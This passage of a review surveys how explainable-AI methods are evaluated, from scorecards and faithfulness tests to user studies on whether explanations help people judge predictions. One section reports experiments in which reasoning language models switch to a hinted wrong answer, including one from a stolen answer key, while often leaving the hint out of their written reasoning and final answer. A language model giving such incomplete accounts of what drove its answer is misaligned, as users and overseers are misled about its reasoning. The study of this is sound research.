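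Developers still build on the question bank. *SimXAI* (2026) turns it into 11 functions that a language model can call when a user types a question. One retrieves the prediction being explained, and the other ten answer questions about it. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), which has a similar purpose, records whether a system can answer factual, "why" and hypothetical questions.

Another approach ranks explanations by depth. The scorecard in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), which grew out of the DARPA programme, has seven levels above a null level with no explanation. Level 1 is a heat map of the parts of the input the model used. Level 2 gives examples of cases the model got right, and level 3 gives examples it got wrong. Level 4 gives the model's decision rules, and level 5 gives the reasons for its failures. At level 6 users can explore what would change the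 output, and at level 7 their feedback improves both the model and its explanations. The paper warns that levels 1 and 2 may increase inappropriate trust, whereas examples of failure let users discard wrong ideas about how the system works. This is plausible, but the level describes what an explanation offers, and a user could see several failures without learning to predict the next one.

### Properties of the explanation itself

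Other researchers evaluate an explanation by checking whether it has desirable properties. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing, and just one in five reported an evaluation with users. Nauta and colleagues then grouped the qualities researchers want from explanations into twelve properties, the "Co-12".

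Six of the twelve properties concern the explanation's content. Correctness is faithfulness to the model, and completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. Consistency means that identical inputs get identical explanations, and continuity means that similar inputs get similar ones. Contrastivity is whether the explanation helps answer "why not?" and "what if?" questions. Covariate complexity is whether people can understand the features the explanation uses. Three more properties concern presentation. Compactness is the explanation's size, composition is its format and organisation, and confidence is whether it includes accurate probabilities. The last three concern the user. Context is relevance to the user's needs, coherence is agreement with what the user already believes, and controllability is how far the user can influence the explanation.

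Coherence and correctness are easy to confuse. Suppose a heat map for a chest X-ray highlights a hospital's label in the corner. A radiologist would find this absurd, but the map may correctly show that the model relies on the label. If researchers asked radiologists to rate how reasonable the map looked, the radiologists would give the method a low score for exposing a real fault in the model.

None of the twelve properties concerns the applicant or the X-ray. They can help explain why a method fails in a user study, since a map that changes at random between runs is unlikely to help anyone. But a researcher could measure all twelve and still not know whether the method leads users to accept fewer wrong predictions.

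User studies also lack a consensus on what to evaluate, according to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 82 of them. Most papers measure understanding, trust and performance, but definitions vary, so two studies that both report "trust" may have measured different things. In the last stage of screening, the review excluded 84 of 274 papers on healthcare applications because they contained no user study, and another 39 because they did not evaluate the explanation.

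### The closest thing to a scored review

There is no standard rubric, and no published review appears to score explanation methods on questions put to users while marking missing evidence separately from failure. The closest is *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a short standard document describing ten attributes of each saliency (feature attribution) method.

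Five attributes describe how the method works:

- determinism: whether it gives the same result every time
- hyperparameter dependence: how much the result depends on settings that the user has to choose
- model agnosticism: how little access it needs to the model's insides
- computational efficiency
- semantic directness: how easily someone can grasp what the scores mean

The other five have experimental tests. Input, label and model sensitivity measure whether the explanation changes, as it should, after a meaningful change to the input, the class it explains or the model. Minimality measures whether the explanation highlights few unnecessary features. Perceptual correspondence measures whether what people see in the map matches the scores behind it.

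Boggust and colleagues collected 33 tests of these five attributes and recorded how 25 methods had done on them. Each combination of method and test is marked as pass, fail, inconclusive or not tested. The marks show that researchers have tested integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks, much more heavily than the lesser-known sufficient input subsets. A ranking based only on passes would make the lesser-known method look worse just because fewer people had tried it. The same four marks would be useful for evidence from user studies.

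Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their marks involve some judgement. If a paper reports that one method beat another, both may pass, both may fail, or only the winner may pass. Where a paper included a control, such as a random explanation, the researchers graded the methods against it. The tests are also open to dispute. A common test of model sensitivity scrambles the numbers in one layer of a neural network and checks that the explanation changes. A computational biologist whom the researchers interviewed objected that the layer might be redundant, in which case the explanation should stay the same and the method would fail unfairly.

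The larger problem is that all 33 tests provide only proxy evidence about trust. A heat map that changes when the model changes meets a minimum requirement, but a radiologist may still be unable to tell from it whether the diagnosis is right.

The marks should not be added up, because a single total would hide the attribute that each user cares about most. In their interviews with nine current or prospective users, the biologist wanted explanations that highlight few features, because colleagues have to read them across long chains of amino acids. A developer of saliency methods wanted every relevant feature shown, in case the model had learned a spurious pattern. Eight of the nine had used saliency methods before, and all eight had chosen them at least partly because they were popular.

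### Ten questions with checkable answers

The ten questions below draw on these sets, but their selection and arrangement are new and have no official standing. Each includes a way for researchers to establish the right answer. Four of the questions are about a single prediction.

1. Is this prediction correct? The researcher uses past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that people have already repaid or defaulted on, and hides the outcomes from the user. This comes close to the definition of appropriate trust that Löfström and colleagues report, in which users try to sort correct predictions from erroneous ones.
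2. What drove it? The answer depends on the model, whatever the truth about the applicant. The researcher can build a model with a known rule, or ask which of two changes would move the prediction more and then try both.
3. What change to the input would alter it? The user proposes a change, and the researcher runs the altered application through the model.
4. How sure is the model? The user estimates the probability that the model assigned to its prediction, and the researcher looks it up.

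Three are about the model as a whole.

5. Does the model use features it should not? The researcher trains one model with a forbidden feature and one without it, and the user says which is which.
6. Where does it fail? Test data show how often the model errs on each kind of applicant, such as the self-employed. The user has to pick out the kinds with the most errors.
7. Which of two models will do better on new data? The user chooses, and the researcher tests both models on cases from a later year or another place.

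The last three are about the training data.

8. Which training examples shaped this prediction? The researcher retrains the model without the examples that the user names and checks whether the prediction changes.
9. Are the data mislabelled or unrepresentative? The researcher deliberately corrupts some labels, or leaves out a group of people, and records whether the user notices.
10. Does this input resemble the training data? The researcher mixes familiar inputs with some from a population that the model never saw. For example, de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021), in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, trained models on white wines and tested them on red.

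The first question is the most important for the loan officer, because she needs the answer to decide whether to accept the prediction. The answer is harder to check in real use than in an experiment, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It has outcomes only for the people it approved, who may differ from those it refused.

Good answers to the other questions may not help answer the first. The officer may know that the model refused an applicant because of a low balance, but not whether that balance is a sign of trouble or the result of having just bought a car. She may know that the model is 95% confident when it is badly calibrated and wrong a third of the time at that confidence level. The other questions still matter for other decisions. The bank needs to know whether a model uses forbidden features before deploying it, even if it is accurate, and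 an engineer needs to find the mislabelled examples to repair the model.

### What each kind of method is designed to answer

In the table below, "direct" means that the method's output answers the question. "Clue" means that users must infer the answer from related information. A dash means that the method was not built for the question. The marks for what drove a prediction and what would change it largely follow Liao and colleagues' mapping where it covers the method. That mapping has no entries for data attribution, concepts, confidence scores or explanations written by language models, so the marks for these are based on what each method produces.

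| Question | Feature attribution | Counter-factual | Similar examples | Data attribution | Concepts | Confidence score | Language-model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it correct? | Clue | – | Clue | Clue | Clue | Clue | Clue |
| 2. What drove it? | Direct | Clue | Clue | – | Direct | – | Direct |
| 3. What change would alter it? | – | Direct | Clue | – | – | – | Clue |
| 4. How sure is the model? | – | – | – | – | – | Direct | Clue |
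| 5. Does it use forbidden features? | Direct | Clue | – | – | Clue | – | Clue |
| 6. Where does it fail? | Clue | – | Clue | Clue | Clue | Clue | Clue |
| 7. Which model will do better? | Clue | – | – | – | Clue | – | – |
| 8. Which examples shaped it? | – | – | – | Direct | – | – | – |
| 9. Are the data faulty? | Clue | – | Clue | Clue | – | – | – |
| 10. Is this input familiar? | – | – | Direct | – | – | – | – |

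Some marks are debatable. A language model can write a paragraph on any of the ten questions, so its column shows what its explanations usually cover. Similar examples are marked "Direct" on the last question on the assumption that they come from the training data and that the user can see how close they are to the current case.

No method has a "direct" mark for the first question, and it is hard to see how one could. If a method could reliably pick out a two-way classifier's wrong predictions, the bank could reverse them to get a more accurate model. Explanations can help only if the user adds something the model lacks, such as knowledge of medicine or the applicant's circumstances.

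A "direct" mark means that a method is intended to help answer the question, but it is not evidence that people who see the explanation will answer better. They may misread a heat map, ignore it or already know what it shows, and the method may be unfaithful to the model.

A dash also does not mean that users will avoid using the method to answer that question. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants saw SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the prediction changed as a single feature varied. They generally read the displayed information correctly. But when asked for information that the explanation did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer without realising it. For instance, they judged how important a feature was from the shape of its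 curve. A user would make a similar mistake by seeing that income counted against an applicant and concluding that she should change it in a particular direction, because a feature attribution does not establish that direction.

Access to further explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues had more success with a chatbot that first told users what the current explanation could not show and then gave them one that could. In an online study with 316 participants, this chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The study tested whether people understood the explanations, not whether they would have made better decisions about credit. The results are still a good reason to also test methods on questions they were not designed for, because users will apply them to those questions anyway.

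### Right answers and opinions

Questions with right answers can also be confused with questions about how useful people find an explanation. De Bie, Lucic and Haned asked both kinds in one study, so it is a good case for comparing them. They worked with a large retailer that wanted to know how far to trust individual forecasts, such as a new store's predicted sales, before the real figures came in.

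RETRO-VIZ combines a score with a chart. The score is based on the idea that a forecast deserves more trust if the training data includes similar stores and the forecast is in line with their sales.

1. Discard the 10% of training examples on which the model makes its largest errors.
2. Find the K remaining examples that are most similar to the new store, and call their average distance from it d₁.
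3. Take the average actual sales of these neighbours, and call the gap between that average and the forecast d₂.
4. Compute R = −[βd₁ + (1 − β)d₂], where β sets the relative weight of the two parts and is normally 0.5.

A higher R means a more trustworthy forecast, and the researchers can rescale it to run from 0 to 1. One store in the paper scored 0.091 because it was much larger than its nearest neighbours and spent more on advertising. Another resembled its neighbours but scored 0.120 because the model predicted far higher sales for it than they had achieved. A store that resembled its neighbours and had predicted sales close to theirs scored 0.874. The chart shows the new store and its neighbours as lines across the features, so users can see where they differ.

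De Bie and colleagues showed charts without scores to 41 data scientists and analysts at the company and asked for their opinions, using statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

| Statement about the chart | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Shows how accurate the prediction is | 63.4% | 29.3% |
| Helps me judge when to trust the prediction and when not to | 87.8% | 7.3% |
| Gives me all the information I need to assess trustworthiness | 34.1% | 43.9% |

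Given these percentages, at least 22 of the 41 must have agreed that the chart let them judge when to trust a prediction but not that it gave them all the information they needed for that. These answers are consistent, since people often make judgements on partial information. But reporting only the 87.8% would give a much more favourable impression than reporting only the 34.1%.

The participants also answered questions that had correct answers. In three pairs of charts, 93 to 98% of them picked the more trustworthy prediction, when guessing would have given 50%. When asked to explain why a prediction was or was not trustworthy, 68 to 83% gave the expected reason. These answers are much better evidence than the opinions, and they show that analysts can read the chart.

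It does not show that they can recognise accurate forecasts, because the right answer in each pair was the prediction with the higher score, and the score is only a rough guide to accuracy. De Bie and colleagues compared the score with the actual error in 117 combinations of dataset and model and found an average correlation of −0.56. Higher scores went with smaller errors, as they should, but a correlation of −0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the variation in error. On the store-sales data, the correlation ranged from −0.06 for a linear regression to −1.00 for a deliberately overfitted model.

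De Bie and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness from correctness and caution that the score can mislead. Of the ten questions, their participants did well on whether an input and its prediction fit the training data, but the study didn't test them on whether the prediction was correct. It also had no group without the chart, so we can't tell how much the chart added to what analysts already knew about stores. The researchers could close both gaps fairly easily by showing half the analysts only the store's details and the forecast, then asking everyone which of two forecasts came closer to the actual sales.

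## Two conditions for justified trust: a true explanation and a checkable prediction

The analysts in de Bie, Lucic and Haned's study read their charts well, but someone can understand an explanation and still have no reason to accept the prediction. The argument for when an explanation does provide one has four steps.

1. An explanation justifies trust in a prediction only if it gives the loan officer evidence that the prediction is correct.
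2. An explanation method gets its information from the model. If it describes the model wrongly, she has no basis for the conclusions she draws from it.
3. Even a true description shows only how the model reached its answer. To find out whether the answer is right, she has to check something in the explanation against what she knows about the applicant or about lending.
4. An explanation therefore justifies trust only if it is true of the model and gives her something to check.

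The officer may have other reasons for trust, such as the model's record on past loans. The argument is only about what an explanation adds to them.

### Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Researchers test indirectly whether an explanation is faithful to a neural network's reasoning, because nobody can read that reasoning off the network's weights and compare the two. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against asking people to judge faithfulness. People who need the explanation don't already know how the model reasons, so their ratings measure only how plausible the explanation looks.

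In the most common test, a researcher deletes the highest-scoring features, or replaces them with neutral values, and runs the model again. The prediction should change a lot, whereas deleting the lowest-scoring features should change it very little. For the applicant whose predicted risk was 60%, SHAP attributed 32.5 points to her balance and 7.5 to her income. Hiding the balance lowers the estimate to 25%, while hiding the income lowers it only to 50%, so the scores pass the test.

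SHAP scores have an advantage in deletion tests because SHAP also computes them by hiding features. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that explanation methods and deletion tests share the same limitations. Deletion also creates inputs unlike the training data. If a grey square covers one lung in a chest X-ray, the diagnosis may change because of the square itself. Retraining the model on images with squares avoids that problem, but the researcher is then testing a different model.

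Another test replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the explanation. If a heat map barely changes, it can't reflect what the model learned. This is a risk with images, where heat maps often resemble the output of a simple edge detector. But passing the test proves little, since a map could depend on the weights and still describe their effect wrongly.

Both tests expose bad explanations better than they confirm good ones. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. A bank could then, for example, show explanations only for the kinds of application where they are faithful enough.

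### A large weight on an uninformative feature

A model with two inputs shows a deeper fault in the deletion test. Let x1 = s + n, where s determines the outcome and n is unrelated noise, and let x2 = n. The best model is x1 − x2, because subtracting x2 cancels the noise and leaves s. Its weights are 1 and −1, so x2 counts as much as x1, although x2 alone is useless for predicting the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

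The deletion test supports the large weight, so a method that scores x2 as important looks faithful. Suppose s and n each have mean 0 and variance 1. The full model makes no errors. Replacing x2 with its average changes the output to s + n and raises the mean squared error to 1. Replacing x1 instead changes the output to −n and raises the error to 2.

Haufe and colleagues give a medical version, in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so the model has to subtract the part of the reading that age accounts for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal pressure is 105 plus half the patient's age, the model's risk score is the reading minus normal pressure, and the average patient is 50 with a reading of 130.

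| Patient | Reading | Normal for age | Risk score | SHAP credit for reading | SHAP credit for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 | 150 | 140 | 10 | +20 | −10 |
| Aged 30 | 130 | 120 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

Both scores are correct, but the explanation for the younger patient attributes all of the risk to being 30 and none to blood pressure. A sensible doctor who compared this explanation with her medical knowledge might well reject the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended this kind of comparison in their flu example.

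In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming and colleagues (2023) derived the scores mathematically and found that several methods cannot give a suppressor a score of zero when the features are correlated. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactuals and common versions of SHAP among these methods.

SHAP's explanation is true in that the model does subtract something for age, but this doesn't justify the way people use the scores. A large weight on an applicant's sex, for example, could mean that the model discriminates, or that it is removing the influence of sex from another feature. To tell which, an auditor needs to know how the features relate to one another in the data, and the scores don't contain that information. Some other methods, such as Pattern, do use it. Pattern measures how each feature on its own varies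 with the model's output, which gives x2 a score of zero.

### What users cannot infer from attribution scores

SHAP scores are also not always enough to answer questions about the model alone. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, as the applicant's 32.5 and 7.5 points add up to 40. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

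The theorem is about small changes to the input, such as whether the predicted risk would fall if the applicant earned slightly more. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its present one, and some of the cases used to compute the average lie outside the range of changes in question.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near this applicant with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

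Suppose a user applies a rule to the scores to decide which of two behaviours the model has. The rule's sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which it is guaranteed to recognise each behaviour, whichever model in the family she faces. By the theorem, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. A coin flip already reaches this limit, with 50% on both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

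To see why, consider a model in which income is the only feature. SHAP gives income the whole gap between the applicant's 60% risk and the 20% average, which is 40 points. Another model could give her the same 60% risk, but with the risk rising if she earned slightly more, where in the first model it would fall. The two models' predictions for people with quite different incomes can also differ in a way that keeps both averages at 20%, so SHAP gives her income the same 40 points in each.

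A bank needs a guarantee only for its own model, not for every possible model, and training may have made that model fairly well behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to infer which way to move a feature and whether a small change to it mattered. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing on the image datasets.

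A low SHAP score on a forbidden feature therefore does not prove that the model ignores it. Changing the feature and rerunning the model many times is a more reliable test. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a model responds to a set of ten pixels, with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply. The theorem does not apply to simple linear models, and it is not about whether a prediction is correct.

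Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) later proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no feature ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every feature in order. Equally good models can rank two correlated features in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. In their credit example, SHAP can rank income as the main factor after about half of the retrainings and the debt-to-income ratio after the rest. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves some features tied.

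An explanation of the model a bank uses can be faithful to that model even if retraining would produce a different explanation. This instability is a problem if the loan officer takes "income matters most" as a fact about borrowers, when it may only reflect how that model happened to be trained.

### Does written reasoning reflect what determined the answer?

Researchers can test the faithfulness of a language model's written reasoning by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Young then asked each question again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, and another was an answer key obtained without permission. In the 10,276 cases where the model switched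 to the hinted answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

Another language model classified the reasoning as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Across models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By type of hint, it was 79.4% for the stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor, and 35.5% for the statement that the model had given the same answer before.

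The rates depend on the judging procedure. A second procedure, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6% and the rate for the professor's hint at 97.3%. Even at the higher overall rate, more than 1,700 switches had no acknowledgement. Young tested none of the leading commercial models, and stronger models have come out since.

The acknowledgement often appears only in the working, which may matter more to users because many products hide or summarise the working. By a rough keyword count, references to the hint appeared in the working about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

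Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it left out the hint. They also sampled more responses to each question. One small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference with the other kinds of hint.

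This is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't help the user much. A loan officer normally reads one explanation, not 16. If a model approved an application because a colleague's note recommended it, but the explanation mentions only the applicant's steady income, she doesn't know to discount the note. The omission misleads her even if everything in the explanation is true.

Other researchers test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, and their results are more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations helped with this for every model it tested, though it also found clear failures. In one, a model's choice about whether to swerve contradicted its explanation after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations help both people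 and language models make these predictions, but how much they help depends on how researchers construct the test questions.

Larger models seem to be better at some kinds of explanation. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own classification of it. The larger models succeeded much more often. But Young found almost no relation between a model's size and how often it acknowledged using a hint. Together, these measurements suggest that a model's written reasoning is informative about its behaviour but often leaves out influences that a user would want to know about.

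### Explanations that let a person check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that faithfulness is largely irrelevant for a single decision, and that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their standard for "help" is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

Fok and Weld's model case is a maze. An AI predicts whether the maze has a way through and explains a "yes" by drawing the path. A person can check the path in seconds by tracing it with a finger, even though finding one may take a long search. If the path runs through a wall, she knows to ignore it and solve the maze herself. The check can confirm a "yes" but can't refute one, because a bad path does not prove that no good one exists. If the AI instead has to identify the nearest of three exits, Fok and Weld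 expect that a path to its chosen exit would not help, but that the shortest path to each exit would.

A medical risk score is much harder to check. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of dying in hospital at 30% and lists her age, blood pressure and a blood test as the main factors. The doctor can confirm all three facts and still not know whether the risk should be 10% or 50%. Whether she survives won't settle it either, since she could live or die at any of these risks.

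The same kind of explanation can let a reader check a prediction in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a reliable encyclopaedia, the reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader can't verify the classification from the highlighted text, because the review may go on to call the film terrible. The rubric should therefore score a method separately for each task.

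Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. All five results where it did showed complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, which include a study of sepsis treatment, 21 showed no complementary performance. The remaining three showed it, but people performed equally well when they saw only the AI's answers and its confidence.

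The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided what counts as verification after the results were public, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. They also treat verification as a matter of degree, which makes the thesis harder to refute. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could make users noticeably better at spotting wrong predictions and still leave them performing worse than a very accurate model alone.

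Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which this report uses. Suppose a model approves two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have accepted the first prediction and overridden the second, although nothing distinguished them. Fok and Weld would have her rely on whichever is more likely to be right, herself or the model, which is better advice for her. The problem is smaller for an experimenter, because bad luck affects people with and without explanations alike. But where chance plays a large part in the outcome, it limits how much any explanation can help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

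### Task boundary, model boundary and model error

Checking a prediction requires knowledge to check it against. Chacha Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, using three concepts. The task boundary separates cases by their true answers, such as applicants who will repay from those who will not. The model boundary separates them by the model's answers. Model error covers the cases where the two disagree. Suppose everyone with more than $5,000 in the bank repays and everyone else defaults, but the model approves only people with more than $8,000. The model is wrong about the applicants in between.

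LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all derive from the model, so the officer can learn from them where the $8,000 line is, but not where the $5,000 line is. She needs both to find the errors. Chacha Chen and colleagues proved more generally that once a user has seen the prediction, an explanation computed only from the model cannot improve her knowledge of the true answer or of the model's errors unless she has some knowledge of the task. The proof assumes that the prediction is the best the model can do for that input, so the explanation cannot reveal a better answer.

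Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of letters with the sports category, but still can't tell whether the article is about sport. At the other extreme, a person who can see that a photograph shows a cat needs no explanation to reject the answer "dog". An explanation can help with a single prediction only when the user knows something relevant but does not already know the answer.

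Such knowledge can be about a feature's relevance, for example that race should play no part in predicting whether someone will reoffend, or about the direction of its effect, for example that more education should lower the prediction. But the user may be mistaken. In one set of hotel reviews, a model used the word "Chicago" to help tell fake reviews from real ones. The word was useful because all the fake reviews were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street. A user who overrode the model because the word seemed irrelevant would often have been wrong.

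The theorem does not cover explanations that bring in information from outside the model. A confidence score helps even an uninformed user if someone has checked it against real outcomes. Similar past cases help if they come with their true answers. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that used such cases. The 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, thought aloud while judging either people's incomes or their professions. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases shown.

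| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI with LIME scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| AI with two similar past cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

LIME scores made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Similar cases helped warn them when the AI might be wrong. When participants had first answered correctly and the AI was wrong, they overrode it 13 times out of 15 if it had also misjudged both similar cases. People also used their own knowledge. One ignored a prediction about a truck driver because he knew that some truck drivers earn good money. With so few participants the percentages are rough, but their comments fit the theory well. They overrode the AI when they had a firm view of the answer, when they disagreed with how it weighed a feature, or when they saw signs that it was unreliable.

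### Untrue explanations that help and true ones that mislead

The requirement that an explanation be true of the model is too strong. Suppose a neural network answers that a maze can be solved, and a separate search program draws the path. The path is a false account of how the network reached its answer, but anyone who follows it to the exit knows that the answer is right. Fok and Weld compare this to people who solve a problem by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. A language model's text can be useful in the same way. If the model writes that an applicant has overstated her income and quotes her payslip, the officer can check this against the payslip, whatever led the model to its conclusion.

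This works only when the officer can check the argument. A fluent argument that she cannot check may persuade her just as well, which is why some researchers test people with deliberately misleading explanations. She also learns nothing about when to trust the network on the next maze by following the path through this one. To judge that, or to answer any question about how the model works, she needs an explanation that is true of the model.

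Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a case in which a heat map highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the first kind of map more convincing, so they accept correct predictions more often and make better decisions, although neither kind reflects the model's reasoning. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. These users also lack good grounds for their trust, because they mistakenly believe the map shows what the model used. They would have good grounds if someone had measured the pattern and told them about it, but the map would then serve only as a confidence score.

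True explanations can also mislead. The model may give a wrong answer for a sensible reason, as with the film review that praised the special effects, which makes the error harder to notice. It may also give a right answer for a reason that looks absurd, as with the 30-year-old whose age seems to raise her risk. In both cases, users rightly compare the explanation with what they know but reach the wrong conclusion.

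Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that people are wrong to treat explainable-AI outputs as a model's reasons. When a colleague gives her reasons for refusing a loan, she shows why refusing seemed right to her, given what she believes and cares about. Graff holds that black-box models have no such beliefs or concerns, and that talking about their reasons may lead users to rely on them too much. He prefers to treat explanations as causal, so that "The low balance raised the predicted risk by 32.5 points" is only a claim about what produced a number.

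## Do explanations help users tell right predictions from wrong ones?

To test whether explanations help people judge if a prediction is correct, researchers show them a mix of correct and wrong predictions and record which ones they accept. In most of these experiments, explanations make people accept more predictions without making them much better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. The clearest exception is an experiment from an electronics factory.

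### Six methods on one task

*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) compared a confidence score with five feature-attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a neural network's output back through its layers to score each pixel. The 139 participants, recruited through a university's social media pages, each saw 24 photographs of objects and animals. Each photograph came with its true label and one explanation, and participants said whether an image classifier had labelled it correctly. Each participant judged four photographs per method, two that the classifier had got right and two that it had got wrong, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

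| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.644 | 1.05 | −0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.603 | 0.784 | 0.421 | 0.59 | −0.49 |
| LRP | 0.583 | 0.748 | 0.417 | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| SHAP | 0.558 | 0.335 | 0.781 | 0.35 | +0.60 |
| LIME | 0.545 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.532 | 0.561 | 0.504 | 0.16 | −0.07 |

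The last two columns are approximate because they apply the signal-detection formulas to the average rates. The paper prints the wrong formulas for sensitivity and specificity. Its formula for sensitivity divides the correct predictions that people accepted by all the predictions they accepted, which is precision, and its formula for specificity has the matching mistake. The reported scores must still follow the standard definitions. Half the predictions were correct, so under those definitions the average of sensitivity and specificity should equal the accuracy, and it does for every method.

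Confidence scores were significantly better than every other method. Integrated gradients barely beat guessing (p = 0.04).

Participants who saw SHAP maps recognised 78% of the wrong predictions, more than with any other method, and Labarta and colleagues conclude that SHAP helped people most to question the AI. But the same participants also rejected two-thirds of the correct predictions. They answered "wrong" about 72% of the time, and their sensitivity (d′) was only a third of that for confidence scores, so SHAP mostly made people answer "wrong" more often, whether or not the prediction was correct. If they had rejected correct and wrong predictions at these rates for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, only 38% of their judgements would have been correct. Grad-CAM would have scored 75%, although people who saw its maps missed more than half of the wrong predictions.

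Participants in the survey knew the true label and had to work out whether the classifier had predicted it. Real users are usually in the opposite position. A loan officer, for example, sees the prediction but doesn't know whether the applicant will repay. A heat map centred on a dog may look much the same whether the classifier answered "husky" or "wolf", while a low confidence score suggests a mistake in either case, so this task may have suited confidence scores better than heat maps. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is "relatively staged".

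The survey also had no group without explanations. People can partly guess from a photograph whether a classifier would get it wrong, for example because the object is half hidden, so the maps may not be the only reason LIME and integrated gradients scored slightly above 0.5. The scoring could also count a good explanation as a failure. Labarta and colleagues describe a classifier that recognised a picture of a horse from the photographer's tag in the corner. A sensible person who saw this in a map would answer "wrong", and the method would lose a point because the label was right.

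### Acceptance rises for wrong predictions too

Studies from before 2020 had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only where the AI was more accurate than both the people and the human-AI team. In that situation, anything that makes people defer to the AI raises their accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used an AI about as accurate as its participants. On three datasets, people who saw the AI's recommendations did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

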